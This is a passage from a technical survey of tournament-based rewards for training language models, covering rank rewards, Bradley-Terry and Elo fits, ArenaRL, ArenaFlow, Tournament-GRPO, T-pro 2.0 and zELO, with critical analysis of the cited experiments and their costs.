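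Rewards from comparisons within a group also cannot measure a policy's overall progress, because the average win rate in a round robin and the average rank reward are always one half, however much the answers improve. Yang and colleagues therefore use the training reward only to check that it is being computed normally, and measure progress with a separate test.

### Fitted Bradley-Terry and Elo scores

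Another option is to fit a Bradley-Terry score to each answer, using the same log loss as for a reward model. In the example, A wins all its comparisons, so raising its score always lowers the loss, and its best-fitting score is infinite.

Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, with agents that play the video game StarCraft II. An agent that wins or loses all its games against the reference opponents has no defined Elo rating. They solve this by adding opponents, which is reasonable for a benchmark. In groups of sampled answers, however, the problem would keep recurring, because one answer will often win every match. A perfectly consistent judge makes it worse. If A beats every other answer, B beats all but A, and so on down the order, the rating gap between each pair of neighbours is infinite.

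The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large scores. A common choice is to minimise:

−Σ ln σ(s_winner − s_loser) + (λ/2) Σ sᵢ²

The first sum runs over matches and the second over answers. With λ = 1, the solution is 0.78 for A and −0.26 for each of the others, which implies A would win 74% of its matches against any of them. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 1.99 and −0.66, and the predicted share rises to 93%. The match results are the same in both cases, so the size of A's lead depends on the strength of the penalty. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which evaluates agents on board games, puts such scores on the Elo scale with an average of 1500. On that scale, the λ = 1 scores would be 1636 for A and 1455 for each of the others.

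In this example λ has no effect on GRPO, because standardising one high score and three equal lower ones always gives 1.73 and −0.58. With more varied results, λ can change the spacing of the middle answers. In a full round robin, the fitted scores always put the answers in the same order as their win rates, so the fit adds little. It's more useful when answers have met different opponents, because it adjusts for the strength of those opponents. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a regularised fit to attempts by software-engineering agents and schedules only 20 of the 28 possible matches among eight attempts.

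Online Elo updates also keep the scores finite, as long as they stop after a fixed number of matches. Suppose all four answers start at 1500, K is 32, and A plays its three matches first, followed by B–C, C–D and D–B. A finishes at 1546, B at 1483, C at 1485 and D at 1486. B has the same record as C and D and comes last only because of the match order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prefers a Bradley-Terry fit when the full record is available, because the fit uses all the results at once. The number of updates also affects A's lead, much as λ does.

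### The fixed spread of rank rewards

Rank rewards have the same spread in every group of the same size. After standardisation, the best of N answers has an advantage of √(3(N − 1)/(N + 1)), and the worst has the negative of that value. For eight answers without ties, the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes evenly spaced levels like these as usual in ranking-based methods.

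The case for using ranks as rewards starts from the weakness in pointwise scoring that led Zhang and colleagues to use tournaments. In one example from training, an AI judge's repeated scores for a single trajectory varied about as much as its scores for different trajectories within a round. When all the scores are that close, GRPO divides by their small spread and turns small random errors into full-sized advantages. Ranks avoid this if the judge can still tell which of two good answers is better by comparing them directly. They then provide a strong signal late in training, when most answers are good and their separate scores hardly differ.

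Ranks also limit the effect of outliers. If seven answers score 0.8 and one scores 0.9, the outlier gets an advantage of 2.65 with standardised scores and 1.53 with ranks. Whether the smaller advantage is better depends on whether the outlier is a much better answer or a scoring error.

The drawback of forced ranks is that the advantages stay the same size even when no answer is better than the others. A consistent pointwise judge would give identical scores to eight equally good answers to a simple factual question, and the policy would not change. Forced ranks would still give the top-ranked answer an advantage of 1.53 and the bottom-ranked one −1.53.

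A group of two answers shows how much of an update can be noise. The winner's advantage is 1 and the loser's is −1. If the judge picks the better answer 90% of the time, that answer's average advantage is 0.8. If the judge is right only 55% of the time, the average is 0.1, but each update is just as large. Random errors slow learning but tend to cancel over many prompts, whereas a consistent bias does not. If a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers, every closely matched group produces a full-sized update towards longer answers.

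Win rates contain some information about how consistent the judge is, which ranks discard. If the judge decided every match among eight answers by tossing a coin, their win rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a perfectly consistent ranking. GRPO removes this difference when it divides by the standard deviation. Without the division, groups with random results would produce updates a little over half as large as those from consistently ranked groups. Removing the division would not help with rank rewards, because their standard deviation is 0.33 in both cases.

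### From the rank of a trajectory to the credit for a step

A rank applies to a whole trajectory, so a decisive search gets the same advantage as a pointless one in that trajectory. ERRL has a similar limitation, since it divides each rating change evenly over the steps. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2026) adds to the ArenaRL tournament by asking the AI judge to explain each win and name the steps that contributed most to it. It then increases the advantages of those steps.

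Steps named in later rounds count for more, because the trajectory was then facing stronger opponents. In a tournament with D rounds, the weight of round m is:

ωₘ = exp(ηm/D) / Σⱼ exp(ηj/D)

The constant η sets how steeply the weights rise. The software adds up the weights of the winning rounds in which the judge named a step. It then divides by the highest such total in the trajectory, which gives each step k a credit gᵢᵏ between 0 and 1. The step's advantage is:

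Aᵢᵏ = Aᵢ + max(Aᵢ, 0) × gᵢᵏ

For example, suppose 16 trajectories play four rounds and η is 1. The weights of the rounds are then 0.17, 0.21, 0.27 and 0.35, in order. The overall winner has an advantage of 1.63. The judge named one of its steps in the first and last rounds, for a total weight of 0.52, and another only in the second, for 0.21. The first step's credit is 1, which doubles its advantage to 3.25. The second step's credit is 0.41, which raises its advantage to 2.30. The winner's other steps keep an advantage of 1.63.

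Because the software divides by the highest total in each trajectory, a trajectory that won only one match also has its named steps doubled. The round weights change the relative credit of steps within a trajectory, but they don't give a step from the final more weight than a step from another trajectory's only win. Trajectories that lose their first match get no step credit, so their useful steps receive the same negative advantage as their mistakes.

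ArenaFlow also builds a collection of written advice, which Zhang and colleagues call skills. After each tournament, a language model combines lessons from the winner's matches into one entry. For later prompts, the software inserts the three most suitable entries into the policy's instructions. The judge reports which entries contributed to the decisive steps, and the software stops using any entry whose average usefulness is negative after at least five evaluations.

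Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 120 steps, with Qwen3-Max as the judge. On the benchmarks Open-Travel (travel planning) and Open-DeepResearch (research), the score is the percentage of non-tied comparisons that the model won against baseline trajectories. Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet judged these comparisons. On DeepResearch Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded reports against reference reports.

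| Method | Open-Travel | Open-DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with pointwise scores | 16.4 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Writing-Zero | 25.8 | 40.1 | not given |
| Pref-GRPO | 32.2 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| ArenaRL | 35.9 | 54.7 | 37.6 |
| ArenaFlow | 55.4 | 69.1 | 43.2 |

The results on the first two benchmarks may favour ArenaFlow because the judge that supplied its training rewards was also one of the two evaluators. The other methods trained with the same judge, but a method that learns more from a judge may also learn more of its biases. ArenaFlow's lead over ArenaRL on DeepResearch Bench is only 5.6 points, but it is better evidence because the main training runs did not use that benchmark's grader.

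The methods in the table also differ in what the training judge received, not only in how they convert comparisons into rewards. The judge received only the final answers for Writing-Zero and Pref-GRPO, but also the reasoning and tool calls for ArenaRL and ArenaFlow. The evaluators on the first two benchmarks assessed the reasoning and tool calls too. ArenaRL's lead over the win-rate method could therefore come from the judge's extra input rather than from the use of ranks.

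Zhang and colleagues tested ArenaFlow on Open-Travel with parts removed or changed. The score fell from 55.4 to 48.6 without step credit, to 41.2 without the collection of skills, and to 51.1 when all rounds had the same weight. ArenaRL, which has neither step credit nor skills, scored 35.9, so step credit alone seems to add about 5 points and skills alone about 13. Most of the improvement appears to come from better instructions rather than from dividing the reward more finely. More instructions did not always help, as the score dropped to 43.6 with six skills per prompt.

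The additions require little extra computation. With eight groups of 16 trajectories, ArenaFlow made 248 calls to language models, compared with 240 for ArenaRL, and used 30% more tokens. It also worked with other training judges, scoring 56.8 on Open-Travel with GPT-5 and 59.6 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Step credit depends on the judge naming the right steps. Zhang and colleagues had three human annotators label the decisive steps in 200 comparisons and used the majority view as the reference. Against these labels, the judge had a precision of 82.4% and a recall of 76.8%. This is good agreement about which steps look decisive, but testing whether those steps caused the win would require changing or removing them and running the comparison again.

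## Tournament formats and what they cost

A rank or win rate depends on the matches used to compute it, and each match requires at least one call to the judge. For a group of eight answers, the shortest formats need 7 matches and the most thorough needs 28. This difference grows over training, because each step covers several prompts and a run lasts hundreds of steps.

### How each format picks its pairs

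A *round robin* compares every pair of answers, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for N answers. No pairing depends on an earlier result, so all 28 matches among eight answers can run at the same time.

*Anchor-based ranking* compares one answer, the anchor, with each of the others, which takes N − 1 comparisons for N answers. It never compares the other answers with each other, so if two of them beat the anchor, only the judge's numerical scores can rank one above the other.

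A *knockout* also takes N − 1 matches, because each match eliminates one answer. Half of the answers play only once. If the draw is random, the two best answers may meet in the first round, and one of them finishes in the bottom half. A *seeded* knockout reduces this risk by ranking the answers in advance and keeping the top-ranked ones apart until the late rounds. ArenaRL gets the advance ranking from anchor comparisons, so for eight answers its seeded knockout takes 7 anchor comparisons plus 7 matches, or 14 comparisons in total.

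*Double elimination* removes an answer after its second loss. Among eight answers, seven must lose twice, which takes 14 matches, or 15 if the eventual winner also loses once.

The *Swiss system* eliminates no answers, and each round pairs answers that have the same record so far. Eight answers play three rounds of four matches, or 12 matches in total. At the end, one answer has three wins, three have two, three have one, and one has none. ArenaRL's Swiss version breaks these ties by the number of matches each answer's opponents won.

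Tournament-GRPO repeats its tournaments in one of two forms. In the binary form, each tournament is an ordinary knockout, which takes seven comparisons for eight answers. In the other form, the judge sees four answers at once and picks two to advance, until only two are left. For eight answers, this takes two judge calls in the first round and one in the second.

| Format | Comparisons for N answers | N = 8 | N = 16 | Successive rounds, N = 8 |
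|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| One random knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Swiss system | (N/2) × log₂ N | 12 | 32 | 3 |
| Seeded knockout | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 4 |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 or 2N − 1 | 14 or 15 | 30 or 31 | 6 or 7 |
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 1 |

AI judges may favour an answer because of its position, so Zhang and colleagues have the judge assess each pair twice, in both orders, and add up the scores. This doubles the number of judgments, to 28 for a seeded knockout of eight answers and 56 for a round robin. A training step with eight groups of 16 answers takes 480 judgments with seeded knockouts and 1,920 with round robins. The 240 calls that *ArenaFlow* lists for ArenaRL seem to count each pair once. Yang and colleagues instead shuffle the answers, which keeps position bias from always helping the same one, but the bias can still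 decide a match.

Counting calls also understates how much a pairwise judge reads, because each call contains two answers. A pointwise judge reads each of eight answers once, for eight readings in total. A random knockout takes only seven calls but requires 14 readings, and a round robin requires 56. The extra reading matters most for agents, whose trajectories can run to thousands of words.

### Why finding the best answer is cheaper than ranking them all

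If the judge never makes a mistake, finding the best of eight answers takes 7 matches, since each of the other seven has to lose once. Eight answers can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and 15 comparisons can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of them, so a full ranking takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case. A seeded knockout with 14 matches therefore cannot always determine the whole order from wins and losses, even with a perfect judge, and ArenaRL uses the judge's scores to determine the rest.

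*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys methods that choose which pairs to compare and learn only which item a fallible judge picked. It treats finding the best item and ranking all items as separate tasks, and measures each method by how many comparisons it makes before stopping. If two items are equally good, no finite number of comparisons will show which is better, so many methods guarantee only a nearly best item, and only with high probability.

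Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, show how to make such a promise with a knockout. Their algorithm, KNOCKOUT, looks for an item that would win at least a share ½ − ε of its matches against the true best, and it may fail with probability δ at most. Each round pairs the remaining items at random and repeats each match to reduce the effect of errors. In round i, the maximum number of repeats per match is:

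mᵢ = ln(2/δᵢ) / (2εᵢ²), where εᵢ = 0.26 × ε / 2^(i/3) and δᵢ = δ / 2ⁱ

A match ends early if one item is clearly ahead. The tolerances εᵢ add up to no more than ε, so small errors in several rounds cannot push the winner too far from the best. Later matches are stricter, and 1/εᵢ² grows by a factor of 1.59 from one round to the next. The number of matches halves, however, so the total per round shrinks by about a fifth, apart from the slowly growing logarithm. Over all rounds, the total for n items is at most a constant times:

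(n/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a full ranking, Falahatgar and colleagues prove that some cases require at least a constant times (n/ε²) × ln(n/δ) comparisons. The extra n appears inside the logarithm because more mistakes matter in a full ranking. A wrong result between two mediocre items can spoil the ranking, but it does no harm when the aim is to find the best item. With eight items and δ = 0.1, the expression for a full ranking is 1.9 times the one for finding the best item, and the ratio grows with n.

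Both results assume that the items have a true order and that the win probabilities fit it. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A's advantage over C must be at least as large as either of the other two advantages and no larger than their sum. The Bradley-Terry model meets these conditions, but a cycle violates them. Without them, the number of comparisons required for both tasks grows with n².

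KNOCKOUT's guarantee can require far more comparisons than training methods can practically make. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, its formula allows up to about 195,000 comparisons for eight items, although matches that end early reduce this. ArenaRL makes 14 comparisons for eight items.

Adler, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Random Knockout Tournaments*, analyse knockouts in which a single match decides each pairing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the strongest player's chance of winning is at least its share of all players' combined strength. Suppose the best of eight answers beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the others are equally good. The best answer is then three times as strong as each of the others, so its chance of winning is at least 3/10, or 30%. In an ordinary bracket it has to win three matches, so its chance is 0.75³, or 42%. Adler and colleagues prove that, when the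 other players are equally good, this balanced bracket is the best format for the strongest player and playing one randomly chosen match per round is the worst. In this example, the worst format lowers its chance only to 39%.

The best answer therefore wins a single-elimination tournament less than half the time. It loses its first match one time in four, and ArenaRL's rank rewards then give it a negative advantage, so training makes the policy less likely to produce the best answer in the group.

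Repeating the matches would help if the judge's errors were independent, as the theory assumes. But Yang and colleagues run their judge at temperature 0, where a language model always picks its most probable output, so it should give nearly the same verdict each time it compares the same two answers in the same order. Their repeats therefore average out the effects of random pairing and presentation order, but not a consistent misjudgment of a pair.

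*Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (Yan, Du et al., 2022) criticises both round robins and knockouts because each pair plays only once, which can make the results very noisy. It also notes that a knockout may need prior knowledge of the players' skill. Its algorithm keeps a list of players who might still be the best and matches the two whose comparison is most uncertain. This works well for players who stay in the pool for many matches. GRPO, however, discards the group after one update and uses every place in the ranking, including the bottom places, which a knockout determines from the fewest matches.

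### ArenaRL's seeded knockout

In ArenaRL, the anchor is the answer the policy produces by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next piece of text. The policy samples the other answers with some randomness, for example at a temperature of 0.8. The judge compares each sampled answer with the anchor and scores both. These scores determine the seeds, with the anchor's scores averaged across its comparisons. In the bracket, the top seed plays the bottom seed, the second plays the second from the bottom, and so on.

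With eight answers, the bracket in the published pseudocode works as intended. If the favourites keep winning, the top four seeds reach the semi-finals and the top two meet in the final. With 16 answers, the size used for most of the main results, the first seed would meet the third, and the second would meet the fourth, in the second round. Seeding is supposed to prevent such early meetings. Even with perfect seeding and a perfect judge, the fifth- and sixth-best answers then finish above the third- and fourth-best. The error is modest, since the third-best answer gets an advantage of at most 0.76 instead of 1.19.

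Zhang and colleagues compared five formats by training a policy with each. The policy started as an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from example trajectories, and Qwen3-Max judged the trajectories. Each training step used eight groups of eight trajectories. Open-Travel has 50 test queries for each of five kinds of travel task, and the scores are again win rates against baseline trajectories. The table's last column averages the scores on the four tasks other than Search, which asks for places near a given location.

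| Training | All five tasks | Search | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond examples | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Anchor | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss system | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded knockout | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Round robin | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout nearly matches a round robin with half as many comparisons, and the overall averages support this. But almost all of the difference between formats comes from the Search task. On the other four tasks, the formats' averages are within 1.4 points of each other, and the seeded knockout has the lowest. Anchor ranking did slightly better on those four tasks with half as many comparisons as the seeded knockout.

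The table gives one score per format and no measure of how much scores would vary across repeated training runs. If each query counts once, the sampling error of a win rate near 30% is about 3 points over 250 queries and about 7 points for a single task. The gap between 32.5 and 32.9 is therefore too small to interpret, but the large differences on Search are harder to explain by sampling error. The experiment compares trained policies, so it does not show how often a seeded knockout ranks the answers in the same order as a round robin.

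### ArenaRL against pointwise rewards

ArenaRL scored 41.8 on Open-Travel in the main comparison and 32.5 in the test of formats. The tournament format was the same, but the group size was 16 in the main comparison and 8 in the test. With groups of two, the score was 20.8. Going from 8 to 16 added 9.3 points, more than the 5.1 points between the worst and best formats, but it also doubled the number of trajectories per step and raised the number of comparisons from 112 to 240. With the larger groups, the score for one-day trip plans rose from 34.9 to 58.0, while the score for Search fell from 69.9 to 66.1.

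GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4 on Open-Travel, no better than the model before reinforcement learning. GSPO, a related algorithm, reached 17.2. Both used the same judge model and criteria as ArenaRL, but their judge saw only the final answer and not the reasoning or tool calls, as was also the case for Writing-Zero and Pref-GRPO in the ArenaFlow comparison. ArenaRL's 25-point lead could therefore come from comparing outputs instead of scoring them, from judging whole trajectories instead of final answers, or from both. A pointwise judge that saw the whole trajectory would have separated the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

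The same problem affects Open-DeepResearch, a set of 100 research tasks. ArenaRL won 64.3% of its comparisons there, against 25.2% for both GRPO and GSPO, but these win rates cover only the tasks in which a model produced a valid answer. ArenaRL did so in 99% of cases, GSPO in 21% and GRPO in 17%, down from 32% before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the failures to models running out of context, the amount of text they can process at once. If missing answers count as losses, ArenaRL's win rate is 63.7% and GRPO's is 4.3%, so learning to finish the task was a large part of the improvement. Unlike a judge that sees only final answers, a judge that sees the tool calls can penalise wasteful searching directly.

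The judge's extra input should matter less in writing tasks, which involve no tool calls. Across three public writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.3, GRPO 73.6, and the model before reinforcement learning 72.2. ArenaRL's 6.7-point lead over GRPO is smaller here, but it is better evidence that comparisons help. On open-ended questions, however, ArenaRL scored 79.1, the same as GRPO and slightly below GSPO's 80.1.

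As with ArenaFlow, the training judge was also one of the two evaluators on the travel and research benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues compared the evaluators' verdicts with human evaluations and found 73.9% agreement, which they take as a sign that ArenaRL did not merely learn the training judge's preferences. This figure supports the benchmarks in general, but about a quarter of the verdicts differed from the human ones, and we cannot tell from an overall agreement rate whether those errors favoured ArenaRL.

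Two further tests of ArenaRL had no pointwise baseline. In the first, ArenaRL raised the Search score from 0 to 71% in 160 steps without the initial training on examples. In the second, an unspecified business metric rose from 69% to 80% on travel queries from the map service Amap.

The scores may also be hard to reproduce. The later *ArenaFlow* paper lists the same GRPO scores, but its ArenaRL scores are lower than the original by 6 points on Open-Travel and 10 points on Open-DeepResearch. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between tournament formats.

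### Repeated tournaments in Tournament-GRPO

Yang and colleagues compare reward designs more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web and write long answers, with eight answers per prompt. Before training, GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each prompt. All methods used the same training data and the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and differed only in how they obtained a reward from the judge.

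For pointwise scoring, the judge gave either one overall score or a separate score for each criterion. GDPO, one of the methods with separate scores, standardises different parts of the reward before combining them. The round robin used win rates as rewards. Yang and colleagues tried five values of M, the number of repeats, for each of the two forms of Tournament-GRPO.

The policies were tested on DeepResearch Bench after 600 and 1,100 training steps. The untrained model scored 32.1. The table lists judge calls per prompt and the available training times.

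| Reward | Calls | Hours | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score | 8 | not given | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| GRPO, score per criterion | 40–56 | not given | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| GDPO | 40–56 | not given | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Binary, M = 1 | 7 | 59.7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Binary, M = 2 | 14 | 62.9 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Binary, M = 3 | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
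| Binary, M = 4 | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Binary, M = 8 | 56 | not given | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Groups of four, M = 1 | 3 | not given | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| Groups of four, M = 2 | 6 | not given | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| Groups of four, M = 3 | 9 | not given | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| Groups of four, M = 4 | 12 | not given | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| Groups of four, M = 8 | 24 | not given | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The headline result of 55.09 is 4.38 points above the strongest baseline, GDPO, a pointwise method that scored 50.71 at step 1,100. The reported improvement of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline is instead the lead over the round robin, which scored 50.57. GDPO's result shows that pointwise scores can be competitive if the method combines them well.

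Yang and colleagues point out that three binary repeats scored 6 points higher than a round robin at step 600 with 25% fewer calls, but by step 1,100 the same setting had fallen 2.8 points behind. Two binary repeats beat the round robin at both checkpoints with half as many calls. A single tournament with groups of four also beat it at both checkpoints and needed only three calls per prompt, although the judge had to compare four long answers in each call.

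The number of calls is a poor predictor of training time. Pointwise methods took 11.5 hours on average, while a single binary tournament took 59.7 hours with one call fewer than the simplest pointwise method. Three of the five pointwise methods in that average scored each criterion separately, which would take more calls than a round robin. Each additional binary repeat added only three to five hours, and four repeats took 15.5 hours less than the round robin with the same number of calls. Longer answers or differences in how many calls ran in parallel might explain the mismatch, but Yang and colleagues don't break the hours down.

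### Ten settings and mostly single runs

The scores move up and down as the number of repeats, M, increases, though they should rise or level off because more repeats reduce the luck of the draw. At step 1,100, the binary scores go from 52.96 with two repeats to 47.81 with three and 55.04 with four. With groups of four, eight repeats gave the worst of the ten tournament scores at step 600 and the best at step 1,100.

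Yang and colleagues suggest that binary matches help early in training, when answers differ greatly in quality, and that larger groups help later, when the differences are smaller. This might explain a gradual shift from one form to the other, but not why three repeats did so much worse than two or four. Random variation between training runs is a simpler explanation. Unless they state otherwise, each result comes from a single run, which is understandable because each run took between 1,696 and 3,648 GPU hours.

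The ten tournament settings averaged 51.8 at step 1,100, with a standard deviation of 3.1. That average is only 1.2 points above the round robin and 1.1 above GDPO, and four of the ten settings scored below both. If all ten settings were equally good and single runs varied this much, the best of ten would typically score almost 5 points above the average. The best setting actually scored 3.3 points above it. Yang and colleagues also chose the best setting on the same benchmark they used to report its score, which favours Tournament-GRPO over baselines with only one setting.

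A repeated knockout could train better policies than a round robin because it concentrates the reward on the winner. Suppose that the judge is perfectly consistent and the number of random draws is large. The best of eight answers then earns 3 points per tournament, while the second-best averages 1.43 and the third-best averages 1. After standardisation, the best answer has an advantage of 2.32, compared with 1.53 under round-robin win rates, and the second-best has 0.61 instead of 1.09. If Tournament-GRPO does train better policies than a round robin with the same judge, this concentration of reward is a more likely cause than a more accurate ranking, since the round robin already compares every pair.

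The judge that supplied the training rewards also graded the main test. To check for overfitting to that judge, Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, grade the step-600 policies again. All four tournament settings beat every baseline, with scores from 38.6 to 43.1 against 35.5 for the round robin. The improvement therefore holds under both judges, although both belong to the Qwen family and might share some biases. Three repeated evaluations gave almost identical scores, but they measured only the noise in grading because the trained policies were the same each time.

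Tournament-GRPO also outscored pointwise GRPO with a smaller policy and with a different training judge. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, its four settings scored between 45.9 and 48.9 at step 1,100, while the better of two pointwise versions of GRPO scored 41.7. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the training judge, they scored between 49.3 and 55.8, against 47.7 for pointwise GRPO. These results are good evidence that tournaments beat ordinary pointwise GRPO in this setting. Neither test included GDPO or a round robin, so the results don't show whether tournaments beat the strongest alternatives.

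Yang and colleagues tested both the round robin and binary tournaments on a second benchmark, HealthBench-Professional, where the differences were much smaller. The round robin scored 51.7. The four binary tournaments scored between 51.1 and 52.5, and only the one with two repeats beat the round robin. GDPO scored 48.2, and the best pointwise method scored 50.6.

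## Reward models that use knockout tournaments

ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO use the results of each tournament for one policy update and then discard them. Developers can instead keep the results and train a reward model on them to score new answers without further matches. They can also train a model to compare pairs of answers and use it to decide the matches in a new knockout tournament whenever they need the best of several candidates.

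### Training data from a bracket

*T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T Team, 2025) presents a Russian-language model from the Moscow company T-Tech. The team used knockout tournaments to collect the preferences for its reward model. For each instruction, several randomly chosen language models write an answer, and the answers compete in a bracket. The draw matches models of similar size and type, because the reward model would learn little from a large model's easy win over a small one. A language model outside the tournament judges each pair of answers in both orders. The team excluded pairs where the order affected the verdict.

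The team obtained more preference pairs than matches by assuming that preferences are transitive. If A beat C and C had beaten D, they inferred that A was better than D. Suppose the true order of four answers is A, B, C, D, and the draw pairs A with B and C with D. The table shows the resulting preferences both when the judge makes no mistakes and when it gets only the final wrong.

| Pair | No mistakes | Wrong result in the final |
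|---|---|---|
| A and B | A (first round) | A (first round) |
| C and D | C (first round) | C (first round) |
| A and C | A (final) | C (final), wrong |
| A and D | A (inferred) | none |
| B and C | none | C (inferred), wrong |
| B and D | none | none |

One mistake in the final makes two of the four preferences wrong. A mistake between C and D would do less damage, because D would advance and lose to A, and the inferred preference for A over C would still be correct.

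A first-round win yields one preference, a second-round win two, and a third-round win four. Preferences per win double each round while the number of matches halves, so with n answers every round adds n/2 preferences, for a total of (n/2) × log₂ n. Eight answers give 12 preferences, seven direct and five inferred, out of 28 possible pairs. Four of the 12 depend on the final, which is often close and therefore easy to misjudge.

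Inferred preferences can be at least as accurate as direct ones, however. Suppose the judge picks the better answer 75% of the time for every pair, with independent errors. In a random bracket of four, the inferred preference is also right 75% of the time. If the judge errs mainly on close pairs, inferred preferences should be more accurate than direct ones, because they tend to compare answers that are further apart in quality. This reasoning assumes that the answers have a true order. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the judge might reverse an inferred preference when shown the pair. The team also do not explain which answer advances when the judge's two verdicts conflict, or whether they discard the preferences inferred from such a match.

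The team then trained a standard pointwise reward model with 32 billion parameters on the direct and inferred pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

The team tested the inferred pairs on a smaller reward model with 8 billion parameters. Adding them to its training set raised its score on a Russian translation of the test set RewardBench 2 from 0.533 to 0.587, with gains in all five categories. The extra pairs required no more judging, but they made the training set larger, and the team did not compare them with the same number of directly judged pairs.

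Changing the judge had almost as large an effect. The model that scored 0.533 was trained on judgments from Qwen3-235B-A22B, while a model trained on those from DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.581. According to the Gen-T Team, the Qwen judge consistently preferred longer answers, regardless of quality. Inferring more pairs from such judgments would reproduce that preference in the additional data.

In a test closer to practical use, the full-sized reward model and four existing ones each scored eight answers to every instruction in Arena-Hard-RU, a set of difficult instructions in Russian. The table shows the win rates, as measured by the benchmark's AI judge, of the answers each model scored highest and lowest.

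| Reward model | Best of 8 | Worst of 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro 2.0's reward model | 92.69 | 70.48 | 22.21 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 89.05 | 74.35 | 14.70 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 90.49 | 77.31 | 13.18 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B | 87.37 | 78.47 | 8.90 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B | 85.93 | 84.91 | 1.02 |

T-pro's reward model was better than existing models at identifying both good and bad answers, though it led the next-best model by only 2.2 points at identifying the best answer. These results are weak evidence of the value of tournaments, because the models also differ in size, language coverage and training data. On the translated RewardBench 2, T-pro's model performed about as well as the existing ones.

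Recognising bad answers was useful for the next stage of training, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 100,000 instructions, and the team paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each. It therefore used the reward model's scores to choose training data for T-pro 2.0, but not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

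### Fitting scores before training

In a knockout, half of the entrants play only once. *zELO* (Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues, 2025) instead compares documents, giving each the same number of matches. It calculates a score for every document before training a *reranker*, a model that reorders search results by relevance to a query.

They wanted to avoid a problem with the usual training data, in which a person marks one document as relevant and software finds others that look relevant but supposedly aren't. When they used more capable models to find these negative examples, the reranker got worse. They inspected the data and found that the supposedly irrelevant documents were on average more relevant than the marked one, but they did not measure this effect in a controlled experiment. Comparisons avoid the problem because no document needs an absolute label.

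The method works in four steps:

1. A search engine retrieves 100 documents for each of 112,000 queries.
2. Several large language models compare pairs of documents, and a smaller model learns to imitate their combined judgment. For each pair, it outputs a probability that one document is more relevant.
3. Software fits a score to each document from a small share of the possible comparisons.
4. The reranker learns to predict these scores from the query and one document at a time.

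To choose the pairs for the third step, the software arranges the documents in a random circle and compares neighbours. It repeats this with new circles until every document has k comparisons. With k = 4, 100 documents need 200 comparisons instead of the 4,950 in a round robin. The random circles also keep the chain of comparisons between any two documents short. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a longer chain makes the difference between the two documents' scores more uncertain.

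Pipitone and colleagues call the scores Elo scores, but they fit all the comparisons together instead of updating after each match. They began with the Bradley-Terry model and switched to Thurstone's because it fitted the data better. If documents i and j have scores eᵢ and eⱼ, the predicted probability that i is more relevant is:

P(i beats j) = (1 + erf(eᵢ − eⱼ)) / 2

The error function, erf, comes from the normal curve. The scores for each query must sum to zero. The reranker then minimises the mean squared difference between its output and the fitted score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

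T-pro's reward model learns from one comparison at a time, whereas each target in zELO combines several, which should average out some of the errors. However, zELO's reranker learns the distances between scores as well as their order, and those distances depend on the assumed curve. Because of the zero-sum rule, the fitted scores alone also do not show whether any of the 100 documents answers the query.

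Training took less than 10,000 hours on H100 processors and used more than 5 million scored query-document pairs. Pipitone and colleagues report that their larger reranker, with about 4 billion parameters, beat commercial rerankers by up to 5 points on NDCG@10, a measure of how well the first ten results are ordered. They also claim that their group of language models produced better data on average than the same number of human annotators. They work for ZeroEntropy, which licenses the reranker, so independent tests would be valuable.

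ZeroEntropy states on its website that fitting only 0.4% of the comparisons gave scores within 0.02 of those from the full set. This figure must come from a group much larger than 100 documents, because linking 100 documents takes at least 99 comparisons, or 2% of the total.

### Selecting an answer with a bracket

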